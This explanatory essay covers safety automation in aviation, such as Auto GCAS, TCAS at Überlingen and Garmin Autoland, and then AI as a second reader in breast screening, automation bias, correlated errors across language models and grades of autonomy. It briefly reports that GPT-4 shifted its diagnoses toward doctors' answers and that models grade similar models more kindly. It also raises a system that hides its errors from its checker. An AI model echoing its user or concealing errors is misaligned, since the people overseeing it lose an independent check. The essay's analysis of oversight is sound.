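Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article from the US Air Force's research laboratory. Ground proximity warnings, which airliners have carried since the 1970s, greatly reduced these accidents, but they can't help a pilot who has passed out in a tight turn.

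The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can act without the pilot. It works in five steps:

1. The software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain.
2. If a crash is likely, it warns the pilot.
3. If the pilot does nothing, it takes control.
4. It rolls the aircraft upright and climbs at 5 g, according to Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force that operates most of its fighters.
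5. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, it returns control to the pilot.

*The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, written by the FAA VAIL Project for developers of similar software for small aircraft, ranks the system's priorities: first do no harm, then don't interfere with the pilot, then avoid the ground. The system switches itself off if it can't confirm which way up the aircraft is, because pulling in the wrong direction could cause a crash.

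Avoiding the ground comes last among the system's priorities because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, which leaves them unprotected. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so software that stepped in early would constantly interrupt them. AFRL, the research laboratory that developed the system with Lockheed Martin, says that it starts the recovery "at the last instant". Waiting makes the prediction more certain, and the software can wait because it reacts much faster than a pilot. In the dive example, a pilot who needs four seconds has to start responding at about 1,260 feet, while the software can wait until 335 feet.

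Because the recovery starts so late, it is harder to let the pilot override it. The test team at first allowed overrides at any time because pilots wanted the final say, but changed its view after the tests. Mark Skoog, quoted by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research center, says that even a slight push in the wrong direction during the recovery took the aircraft below its minimum height. An override normally protects against faulty automation, but in the last second before a crash there is no time to correct a mistaken override.

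Slower aircraft need a different recovery. A fighter has enough thrust to climb away from almost any terrain, while a small propeller aircraft may not be able to climb over a ridge. But it can turn tightly, so the versions for such aircraft choose between climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right.

### Its record and a failure in Korea

According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an older count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and the laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, describes cockpit video of what was then the fourth confirmed save. The FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16s had no ground collisions in more than eight years with the system.

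These counts come from organizations that built or promote the technology, and some of the pilots might have recovered without it. But it is hard to argue that an unconscious pilot in a dive would have recovered. A long period without such accidents is stronger evidence than the number of saves.

Auto GCAS can also be unavailable when a pilot needs it. On May 6, 2023, an F-16 took off from Osan Air Base in South Korea and entered cloud. Eleven seconds after takeoff, it lost part of its electrical power. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, this disabled Auto GCAS and the button a pilot can press to request the same recovery. It also corrupted the main attitude display, which shows whether the nose is up or down and whether the wings are level. The display kept moving in response to the controls, and the pilot got no warning to stop using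 it.

About 30 to 45 seconds later, the horizon lines vanished from his head-up display. The main attitude display kept giving false readings, at one point showing the nose rising 18 degrees in less than a second while he was pushing it down. He briefly saw the ground through a gap in the clouds and leveled the wings. Back in cloud, his standby instrument showed the nose pointing down, which contradicted both the main display and what he had just seen. He tried several times to work out which was right. Two and a half minutes after the power loss, he ejected at 710 feet and survived with minor injuries.

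He had far more time than the pilot in the dive example, and he noticed that something was wrong. But he couldn't finish the diagnosis, because his two instruments disagreed and he had no third to compare them with. Auto GCAS, the one system that might have recovered the aircraft without a diagnosis, had failed for the same reason as his display. Switching itself off was still the right response, since it no longer had reliable attitude data either.

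The investigators could not find out why the power failed because the crash destroyed the evidence. The U.S. Air Force (2026), in *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, reports that it is expanding and upgrading Auto GCAS on the F-16.

### Überlingen: two advisers who disagreed

TCAS, the collision avoidance system, warns pilots in two stages. A traffic advisory tells them to look for the other aircraft, and if the danger grows, a resolution advisory tells them to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

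On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Their paths crossed, and the Swiss air traffic controller responsible for them noticed late. The table counts from the traffic advisory:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic. |
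| 7 s | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend. |
| 14 s | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757 descends. |
| 21 s | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev continues to descend. |
| 28 s | TCAS tells the 757 to descend faster. |
| 42 s | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 50 s | The aircraft collide. |

All 71 people died, most of them children on their way to a holiday in Spain.

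The crews had enough time to avoid the collision, which came 36 seconds after the first resolution advisory. TCAS is designed for a pilot who responds within five seconds and then climbs or descends at about 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If both crews had followed their advisories this way, each aircraft would have moved more than 700 feet vertically, in opposite directions.

Either the controller or TCAS alone would probably have prevented the accident. If the 757 had stayed level, the controller's instruction would have taken the Tupolev below it. But TCAS sent its advice only to the pilots, so the controller didn't know what it had advised. The 757's crew reported their descent to him 23 seconds after the advisory began, but he did not take it in. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled the main telephone line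 and part of his own collision warning system.

The Tupolev's crew had seconds to choose between following TCAS and following the controller, and their manuals and the international rules did not make clear which took priority. German investigators found the rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and counted this among the causes, along with the controller's late response, the crew's descent against the TCAS advice and the staffing at night. The same conflict had already arisen in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. The violent evasive maneuver injured about 100 people.

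The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, tightened its rules in 2003. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never maneuver against it. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions that would change its path. A later version of TCAS is also better at reversing its advice when one of the crews does the opposite.

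Giving priority to TCAS makes sense because it updates its data about once a second and coordinates both aircraft, while a controller works from radar that updates more slowly and has to speak to each crew in turn. Under this rule, pilots will also follow TCAS when it is wrong. But with half a minute left, they can rarely tell whether TCAS or the controller is wrong, and a fixed rule at least makes both aircraft's movements predictable.

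### Missed alarms and false alarms

Pilots are more likely to obey a warning that is usually right. Billings describes how early ground proximity systems gave so many false alarms that some crews distrusted genuine ones, with fatal results. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer dangers but produces more false alarms. More complex software can reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, but Billings warns that it may also make the system less dependable.

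When the danger is rare, even an accurate alarm is usually false. Suppose a danger arises on one flight in 10,000, so that a million flights include 100 dangerous ones. The first alarm in the table below detects 99% of the dangers and goes off wrongly on 1% of the safe flights. The second detects only 90% but goes off wrongly on 0.1%. If crews obey the first alarm 70% of the time and the second 90% of the time, the results are:

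| | Sensitive alarm | Less sensitive alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers detected | 99 | 90 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 1% | 8% |
| Dangers detected and obeyed | 69 | 81 |

The alarm that misses more dangers prevents more accidents, because crews take it more seriously. The figures are invented, and if crews obeyed both alarms equally often, the one that misses fewer dangers would prevent more accidents. This is one argument for training pilots to follow TCAS without debating it. Auto GCAS doesn't need the pilot to obey, but it still has to avoid false alarms because pilots can switch it off.

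Better information can reduce both missed alarms and false alarms. Neogi and colleagues compare monitors that try to detect whether an electric aircraft has too little battery left to finish its flight. How well each monitor performs depends on the data it receives. Warning in two stages, as TCAS does, also eases the problem. The first stage can be sensitive because the crew only has to look, so a false alarm takes little more than a moment of their attention.

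### When the pilot cannot fly at all

Auto GCAS returns control after a few seconds, so it helps only if the pilot can fly by then. Garmin's Autoland, designed for small aircraft with one pilot, can complete the flight. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start itself if the pilot seems unresponsive. It chooses an airport based on weather, terrain, fuel and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. A pilot who recovers can switch it off.

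Autoland removes the need for anyone on board to diagnose a problem or fly the aircraft, so the remaining delay is the time it takes to notice that the pilot is incapacitated. A passenger may be slow to realize that a quiet pilot is unconscious, and the automatic start matters most when the pilot is alone.

Its first use in a real emergency came on December 20, 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air 200 flying from Aspen to the Denver area. The cabin suddenly lost pressure, the two pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the system started automatically. According to the operator, the pilots were able to fly but let the system continue because they were in icy cloud over mountains and didn't know why the pressure had failed. They monitored it through the landing at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, and nobody was hurt.

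The flight therefore showed that the system could land an aircraft in a real emergency, with alert pilots ready to intervene. It did not test whether the system can recognize an unconscious pilot. The operator also said the system is all-or-nothing, so the pilots could not let it handle descent and navigation while they did the rest. That simplicity suits a passenger who can't fly but gives a working crew fewer options.

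### Whether protection invites risk

People may take more risks when they feel protected, which could cancel out the benefit. Billings found some evidence of this in aviation. Devices that warned pilots of a missed altitude or a wrong flap setting were meant as a second line of defense, but after years of reliable service, pilots came to use them as the first. He cites two airliners that crashed on takeoff in the late 1980s, a Northwest flight at Detroit and a Delta flight at Dallas. Each crew had apparently failed to check the aircraft's configuration, and neither warning system alerted them. At Perpignan, the A320's crew deliberately slowed down to demonstrate a protection that was no longer working.

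How much this matters depends on how effective the protection is. A system that prevents a fraction p of accidents stops being worthwhile if people get into danger more than

1 / (1 − p)

times as often. For a warning that prevents half of the accidents, that is only twice as often. If Auto GCAS really prevents 98% of crashes into the ground, pilots would have to get into such situations 50 times as often to cancel its benefit. The F-16's record makes an increase on that scale very unlikely. A smaller increase is possible, and it would inflate the number of saves, since some of the saved pilots might have flown more carefully without the system.

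A safety system can also be designed to discourage reliance on it. Auto GCAS activates only when a crash is imminent, and its 5-g climb ruins whatever the pilot was trying to do. Relying on a flap warning has no such drawback, because it sounds in time for the pilot to fix the problem without embarrassment. Protection of that kind needs regular testing, because the people who depend on it may have stopped checking for themselves.

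## AI as a second opinion: redundancy in decision support

A cockpit alarm warns of one kind of danger, such as rising terrain. An AI system can give a second opinion on an ordinary judgment, such as whether an X-ray shows a tumor. How much this helps depends on which errors the person and the AI share, and on what the person does when they disagree.

### When a second opinion reduces errors

Suppose a doctor judges 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. An AI judges the same cases and gets 80 wrong, and in 40 cases both give the same wrong answer. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only about 8 cases.

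The AI could therefore correct 60 of the doctor's errors, but it could also talk the doctor out of 40 correct answers. If the doctor accepts a share a of the good corrections and a share b of the bad ones, the number of errors left is

errors = 100 − 60a + 40b

| Good corrections accepted | Bad corrections accepted | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 |
| 50% | 30% | 82 |
| 70% | 30% | 70 |
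| All | All | 80 |
| All | None | 40 |

A doctor who accepts half of the AI's good corrections and 30% of its bad ones does better than without the AI, but slightly worse than the AI alone. Even a doctor who accepted every good correction and rejected every bad one would still make 40 errors, because in those cases the AI agrees with the doctor's wrong answer.

Designers can try to reduce the shared errors, or help the person tell good corrections from bad ones. The order in which the opinions appear affects both:

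| Arrangement | What it does to the dependence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The person sees the AI's answer before forming their own | The person may adopt the AI's errors |
| Human first | The person decides before seeing the AI's answer | The person may cling to a wrong answer |
| Independent readings with a third judge | Neither sees the other's answer | The judge may share the blind spots of one side |
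| AI comments only when it disagrees | The person works alone unless the AI objects | The person may take silence as confirmation |

Breast screening is a good place to compare these arrangements because many missed cancers come to light within a few years. In many European programs, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. A cancer diagnosed after a normal result but before the next screening is called an interval cancer.

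### The Swedish trial

MASAI, the first randomized trial of AI in breast screening, ran in southwest Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists.

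Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the AI-supported reading worked:

1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of all examinations at each score.
2. Two radiologists read the examinations with a score of 10. One radiologist read each of the others.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. They first read the images without the AI's marks, then with them. The marks were available only for scores of 8 or more.
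4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. They had instructions to recall the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

The score therefore came before the human reading and the marks came after it. The table combines the final results with earlier figures from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*:

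| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, the radiologists found 29% more cancers per woman screened and did 44% fewer readings. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the drop could be due to chance. The result met the trial's preset goal of showing that the rate would not rise by more than 20%.

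Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced before the next screening. Finding them early may still make treatment easier, but some might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were still in situ, meaning that they had not spread into the surrounding tissue.

The design also has a possible common-cause failure. If the AI wrongly gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the examination instead of two, that radiologist sees a reassuring score, and no marks appear if the score is below 8. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, so roughly one in ten would have had a single reader. The results suggest that the AI's help more than made up for this, at least among these readers. All 16 worked at one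 center, and most had over five years of experience.

### The German safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and each could choose between ordinary software and a viewer with AI. The AI could flag an examination as suspicious after a radiologist had judged it normal.

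The AI tagged 57% of all examinations as normal, and the radiologists could see these tags in their work list. It also rated about 1.5% as highly suspicious. If a radiologist using the viewer judged one of these normal, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area and asked for a second look. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group:

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
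| A radiologist had judged it normal, so the alert appeared | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The woman was called back for tests | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

An alert appeared in fewer than one examination in 100, and about one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, for a total of 204 cancers. That is a low rate of false alarms for a disease found in about six women per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them. The radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of the women in those cases had cancer.

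Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations the AI had tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those it had not classified. They still found 20 cancers among the tagged examinations. The tag is meant to reduce the time spent on easy cases, but spending less time also weakens the human check on any cancer the AI has missed.

After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI, at 6.7 per 1,000 women compared with 5.7 without it. The recall rates were similar. This comparison is less certain than the Swedish one because the radiologists chose when to use the AI and could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and the rest in their usual software, which left more of the likely cancers in the comparison group.

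The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of about 8%, so more than half of the reported gain comes from the adjustment, which accounted for the AI's tag and the radiologists who read the images. Some bias could remain if radiologists also switched software because an image looked difficult to them. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found a difference of 0.8%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

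PRAIM also has no results on interval cancers yet. In situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, so it is unclear how many of the additional diagnoses benefited the women. The study team included researchers from Vara, the company that makes the software.

### Independent readings and a third judge

Independent readings let researchers measure how far human and AI errors overlap. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 15,356 German women. The radiologists could not see the AI's results until a consensus meeting, which covered every case that any of the three had flagged.

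The three readers together found 115 cancers. The average radiologist missed about 24% of them and the AI missed 11%. These rates predict how many cancers a pair would miss if its errors were independent:

| Pair | Misses expected if independent | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 6 | 10 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 3 | 4 or 5 |

Both pairs missed more cancers than they would have if their errors were independent, though the numbers are small. The count leaves out any cancer that all three missed, so the true overlap in misses is probably larger. The pair with the AI did better mainly because the AI missed fewer cancers than the average radiologist.

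The AI and the radiologists also tended to miss different cancers. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were all of a less aggressive type. Four of the 13 cancers it missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type that is harder to treat. Adding the AI led to the detection of 10 more cancers, but it also raised cases at the consensus meeting from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838.

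Whoever settles disagreements between two readers can also lose the benefit of having independent readings. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using old mammograms from 50,000 women at two centers in London. They replaced the second radiologist's reading with an AI's, and 22 professional readers, working in pairs, settled the cases that needed a further decision. The women had been followed for more than three years, so the researchers knew who later developed cancer.

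Before the judges decided, at least one reader in the AI arrangement had flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, compared with 15% for two human readers. After the judges decided, these figures fell to 9% and 6%. The judges had rejected most of the AI's early warnings, and overall detection was about the same as with two human readers.

The judges had reasons for this. They correctly overruled the AI 2,307 times when it flagged a healthy woman, and wrongly in only 93 cases of cancer. In 36 of the 84 wrongly overruled cases that the researchers could check, the AI had marked the wrong place. It often added false marks too, and it could not compare the images with earlier ones. But human readers had not recalled the early cancers either, and a human judge is likely to find the same cases unconvincing, so an independent second opinion is worth little if the judge can't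 see why it might be right.

The judges also had more work. At one center, the share of cases that needed them rose from 3.9% to 9.4%. Warren and colleagues still estimate that total reading time would fall by 40%, because one of the two initial readings disappears.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies covering about a million examinations. When the AI decided how many people should read an examination, detection stayed the same and recalls fell by 11%. When it replaced one of two readers, detection also stayed the same, but recalls did not clearly change. Most of the studies simulated these decisions on old images, so they could not show how radiologists would respond to the AI.

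### Who should go first

People who see an AI's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. The effect also appears outside medicine. *First Impressions*, a 2026 study of online shopping, found that AI summaries of customer reviews swayed people most when the summaries came before the reviews.

Radiologists can also be more skeptical of an AI than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four radiologists reviewed first readings from either an AI or another radiologist. The odds that they corrected a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. They also corrected more errors when they knew the source of the first reading (19% compared with 14%).

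Final accuracy was still lower when the AI went first, at 81% compared with 85%, because the AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists. The reviewers also dismissed 13 of its correct findings. The sample contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, which may have made the readers more suspicious overall.

Having a person answer before consulting an AI protects their initial judgment from its influence, but the AI may be swayed by that answer if it sees it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested both doctor-first and AI-first orders with 70 US doctors and a version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In the doctor-first group, doctors pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had instructed the model to analyze the case independently before considering those answers.

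When the model saw the doctor's three diagnoses first, its own list included all of them in 48% of the cases checked, compared with 3% when it had not seen any doctor's answers. A doctor may take this agreement for confirmation, although the model is partly repeating the doctor's answers. The simplest remedy is for the software to run the model on the case alone and save the model's answer before receiving the doctor's.

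Doctors scored 75% with ordinary reference works, 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, and 82% when the doctor did. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. AI-first doctors did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. This is less surprising given that the AI scored 87% by itself, so deferring to it was usually a good strategy. Almost none of this advantage would remain on cases where the AI was wrong.

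### When the advice is wrong

Researchers measure how often people accept bad corrections by deliberately giving them wrong advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions affected very experienced radiologists less, but still lowered their accuracy from 82% to 46%.

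Training doctors to use AI does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI. All could consult a language model's advice on six cases and were free to ignore it. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice had no errors.

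This trial compared wrong advice with correct advice, so part of the gap comes from losing the benefit of correct advice. A simulation with 223 health professionals also included a baseline without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that wrong advice pushed the professionals' accuracy well below that baseline, while correct advice made a right decision far more likely. According to the same review, the AI's explanations do not reliably help and sometimes make people trust a wrong answer more.

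People may rely too much on AI partly because they have little incentive to check it. Checking takes effort, and accepting the AI's answer usually works well enough. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants who were paid extra for independent decisions relied less on wrong advice, and the combined performance of people and AI improved. Hospitals are unlikely to pay doctors extra for disagreeing with AI, but they could measure how often each doctor catches known AI errors, much as airlines test pilots with simulated faults.

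### Skill after working with AI

A human check can also weaken over time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) lists colonoscopy and breast screening among the areas with the best evidence that AI helps. During a colonoscopy, the software marks possible polyps on the video. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so a common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

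In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors performed without AI after getting used to it. Four Polish centers had introduced AI for some of their colonoscopies. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after.

This fits Bainbridge's prediction that people lose skills they no longer need. But the study of 1,443 patients was observational, and the two periods may have differed in other ways, such as which patients doctors used the AI for. Three months is also a short time to lose an old skill. If doctors had instead become less attentive because they were used to waiting for the software's marks, the figures would be the same, and the problem might be easier to reverse.

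Under either explanation, a hospital that tests its doctors only before it introduces AI will overestimate how well they can check the AI a year later, or take over when it is down. Regular sessions without AI would keep the estimate current and give the doctors practice.

### Can a person and an AI beat the better of the two?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes catching an AI's errors from synergy, in which the person and the AI together outperform either alone. Synergy is rarer. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that pairs did worse on average than the better partner alone, although they usually did better than people alone. Pairs tended to gain when the person was the stronger partner and to lose when the AI was.

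The formula at the start of this section explains this pattern. A person who is better at the task is usually also better at judging the advice. When the AI is much better at the task than the person, most of the person's vetoes are mistakes.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 doctors access to a language model. Those with access had a median score of 76% and the others 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Everett and colleagues used the same cases a year later and got a much larger gain by having the model list where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, but the doctors still did not beat the model alone. When doctors assessed a case before seeing the AI's input, their scores on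 the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after seeing it and fell in 12.

Screening offers better evidence of synergy. In one Swedish study of 55,581 women that Sossavi, Roy and Molière include, the AI alone found 4.43 cancers per 1,000 women, two radiologists found 4.50, and one radiologist with the AI found 4.70. But the radiologist with the AI also recalled 2.8% of the women, compared with 1.6% for the AI alone. MASAI had no group with the AI alone, so it can't show whether radiologists with the AI do better than the AI by itself.

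The comparison will keep changing as AI improves, but a better AI is not always a more useful second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of the software family that MASAI used, on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, the figure stayed at about 45%. The upgrade mostly helped with cancers that people were already catching, which is valuable if the AI replaces a reader but adds little if two people still read every image.

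### Several models are not several independent voters

If a second opinion from a person is expensive, a hospital might instead ask several AI models and take a vote. As with redundant computers, this works only to the extent that the models fail independently. Language models are likely to share errors because they learn from much of the same text, their developers use similar methods, and some models learn from the output of others.

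*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four choices, two models that picked a wrong answer at random would agree only a third of the time. Matching errors are more dangerous than differing ones because a vote can't expose them. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the errors of the larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies.

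Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. When they asked a model to grade others, it gave higher scores to models that resembled it. A model that checks another may therefore be weakest at catching the errors it would have made itself.

These measurements come from test questions, many of them multiple-choice, and from models that newer ones have since replaced. The overlap on a particular medical or legal task could be larger or smaller. Still, the measurements show that different brand names are poor evidence that two models are independent.

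Asking one model the same question several times is a cheaper form of redundancy. Everett and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 could suggest different diagnoses for the same case, so a vote among repeated answers can remove occasional errors, but not an error that the model makes every time. Rewording the prompt has the same limit if every version leaves out the same fact.

Mixing different models can make the result worse. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025), Wenzhe Li and colleagues had a model merge several draft answers into one. The results were better on average when all the drafts came from the single best model than when they came from several different models, because the weaker models lowered the quality of the drafts. Mixing models helps when they are about equally good and make different mistakes.

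A developer who wants a second model should therefore choose it by how often it is right when the first is wrong, measured on cases like those it will face. A model with lower overall accuracy can be the better choice. Different information may help more than a different model, as it does with altitude instruments. For instance, one model could read the current mammogram while another compares it with earlier ones. The AI in the London study could not make that comparison.

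### Do principles for engineered machines apply to learned systems?

The principles of redundancy come from valves, sensors and programs that engineers specified in advance, but nobody writes down the rules a neural network uses to recognize a tumor. Its errors don't come from broken parts, and engineers can't inspect its design for a shared flaw as they could with the A330's flight computers. One could therefore argue that redundancy calculations are meaningless for learned systems.

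The screening studies partly answer this objection. Hospitals can find out whether a second opinion helps without understanding how the AI works, by counting how often it and the radiologist miss the same cancer and recording what the radiologist does when they disagree. Lehnen and colleagues counted the shared misses, while PRAIM and the London study recorded how often people accepted or overruled the AI. Nobody had specified the inner workings of any of these systems. Knight and Leveson also had to run their 27 programs to discover that the programs failed together, even though those programs were engineered.

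The objection is stronger when applied to how long such a measurement stays valid. Vara updated the software ten times during PRAIM, including three changes to the AI models. In the London study, images from Siemens machines made up only 0.9% of the AI's training data, and on those images the arrangement with AI seemed to do worse than two human readers, though the sample was small. Warren and colleagues also cite a case where a software upgrade to the X-ray equipment changed an AI's performance. Aircraft sensors can drift too, but their makers know which conditions affect them. A hospital using a learned system has to measure its performance again after every change to the model, the equipment or the patients.

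A language model's answers can shift toward what its user expects, a problem that older machines such as altimeters did not have. GPT-4's diagnoses, for example, shifted toward the doctor's. Whether a model's opinion is independent of the user's therefore depends on each conversation as well as on the model, and the software around the model has to protect that independence.

Screening is also an unusually favorable case because the task is narrow, the readers see thousands of similar images, and the cancer registry shows within a few years who was right. A language model that advises on a contract or a business plan gets questions that rarely repeat and may never have a clear answer, so nobody can estimate with the same confidence how often it and the person it advises will make the same mistake. These studies also cover only unintentional errors, so they provide no evidence about a system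 that hides its errors from the person checking it, which would make its failures depend on the check itself.

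## What an AI adviser may do unasked, and how its errors are undone

The harm from an AI's wrong output depends on what the software is allowed to do before a person responds, and on whether anyone can undo it afterward. An AI's mark on an X-ray does nothing to the patient by itself, and the radiologist can ignore it. Other AI systems act as well as advise, such as an email assistant that might draft a reply for its user or send the reply itself.

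### Grades of authority

In 1978 two engineers, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, published a ten-level scale of automation. At the bottom the person does everything, and at the top the computer decides and ignores the person. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, still treat a ten-level scale as the standard example. Five grades are enough for most practical purposes:

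| Grade | What the software does | If the person doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Shows information | Nothing happens |
| Recommend | Proposes an action for the person to carry out | Nothing happens |
| Act after approval | Prepares an action and carries it out once the person agrees | The action waits |
| Act unless stopped | Announces an action and carries it out after a delay | The action goes ahead |
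| Act alone | Acts, and may report it afterward | The action has already happened |

If the person overseeing it is busy or asleep, software that needs approval cannot act, while software that acts unless stopped will go ahead.

Suppose an assistant proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are wrong. Its user looks at 60% of the proposals before a deadline and recognizes 80% of the wrong ones they look at. If the software acts unless stopped, the user sees 12 of the 20 errors in time and stops about 10 of them, and the other 10 or so get through. If the software needs approval and the user eventually looks at everything, 4 errors get through, but 400 actions are late. Approval is the better choice when lateness does little harm, but a poor one when a late action is as bad as a wrong one.

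One system can have different grades of autonomy for different tasks. It might collect data by itself, recommend a decision and wait for approval before acting on it.

### Europe's levels for aviation

EASA, the European aviation regulator, uses a scale of this kind for machine learning. In guidance from March 2024, EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval, and sorts systems by how much of it the person keeps:

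| Level | Example | Person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Software predicts how traffic will develop | Full |
| 1B: assistance | Software suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or changes | Full |
| 2A: cooperation | An automatic landing that the pilot can break off | Full |
| 2B: collaboration | A virtual copilot that shares tasks with the pilot and can reassign them during the flight | Partial |
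| 3A: safeguarded automation | A fleet of drones whose supervisor can end a flight after an alert | Limited |
| 3B: unsupervised automation | No person takes part in the operation | None |

Each system has one permanent level, based on the most it can do, and a manufacturer in doubt must assume the higher level. The level and the seriousness of a potential failure both help determine how much evidence the manufacturer must provide.

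Level 2A doesn't show how much a design depends on the pilot's attention, because it combines two different grades of automation. One is an assistant that sets the aircraft up for landing after the pilot has decided to land. The other is an automatic landing that continues unless the pilot intervenes. EASA gives the pilot full authority in both cases because the pilot can monitor and override everything. But if the pilot is distracted, the assistant waits for a decision, while the automatic landing continues.

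### Where the aviation rules stand

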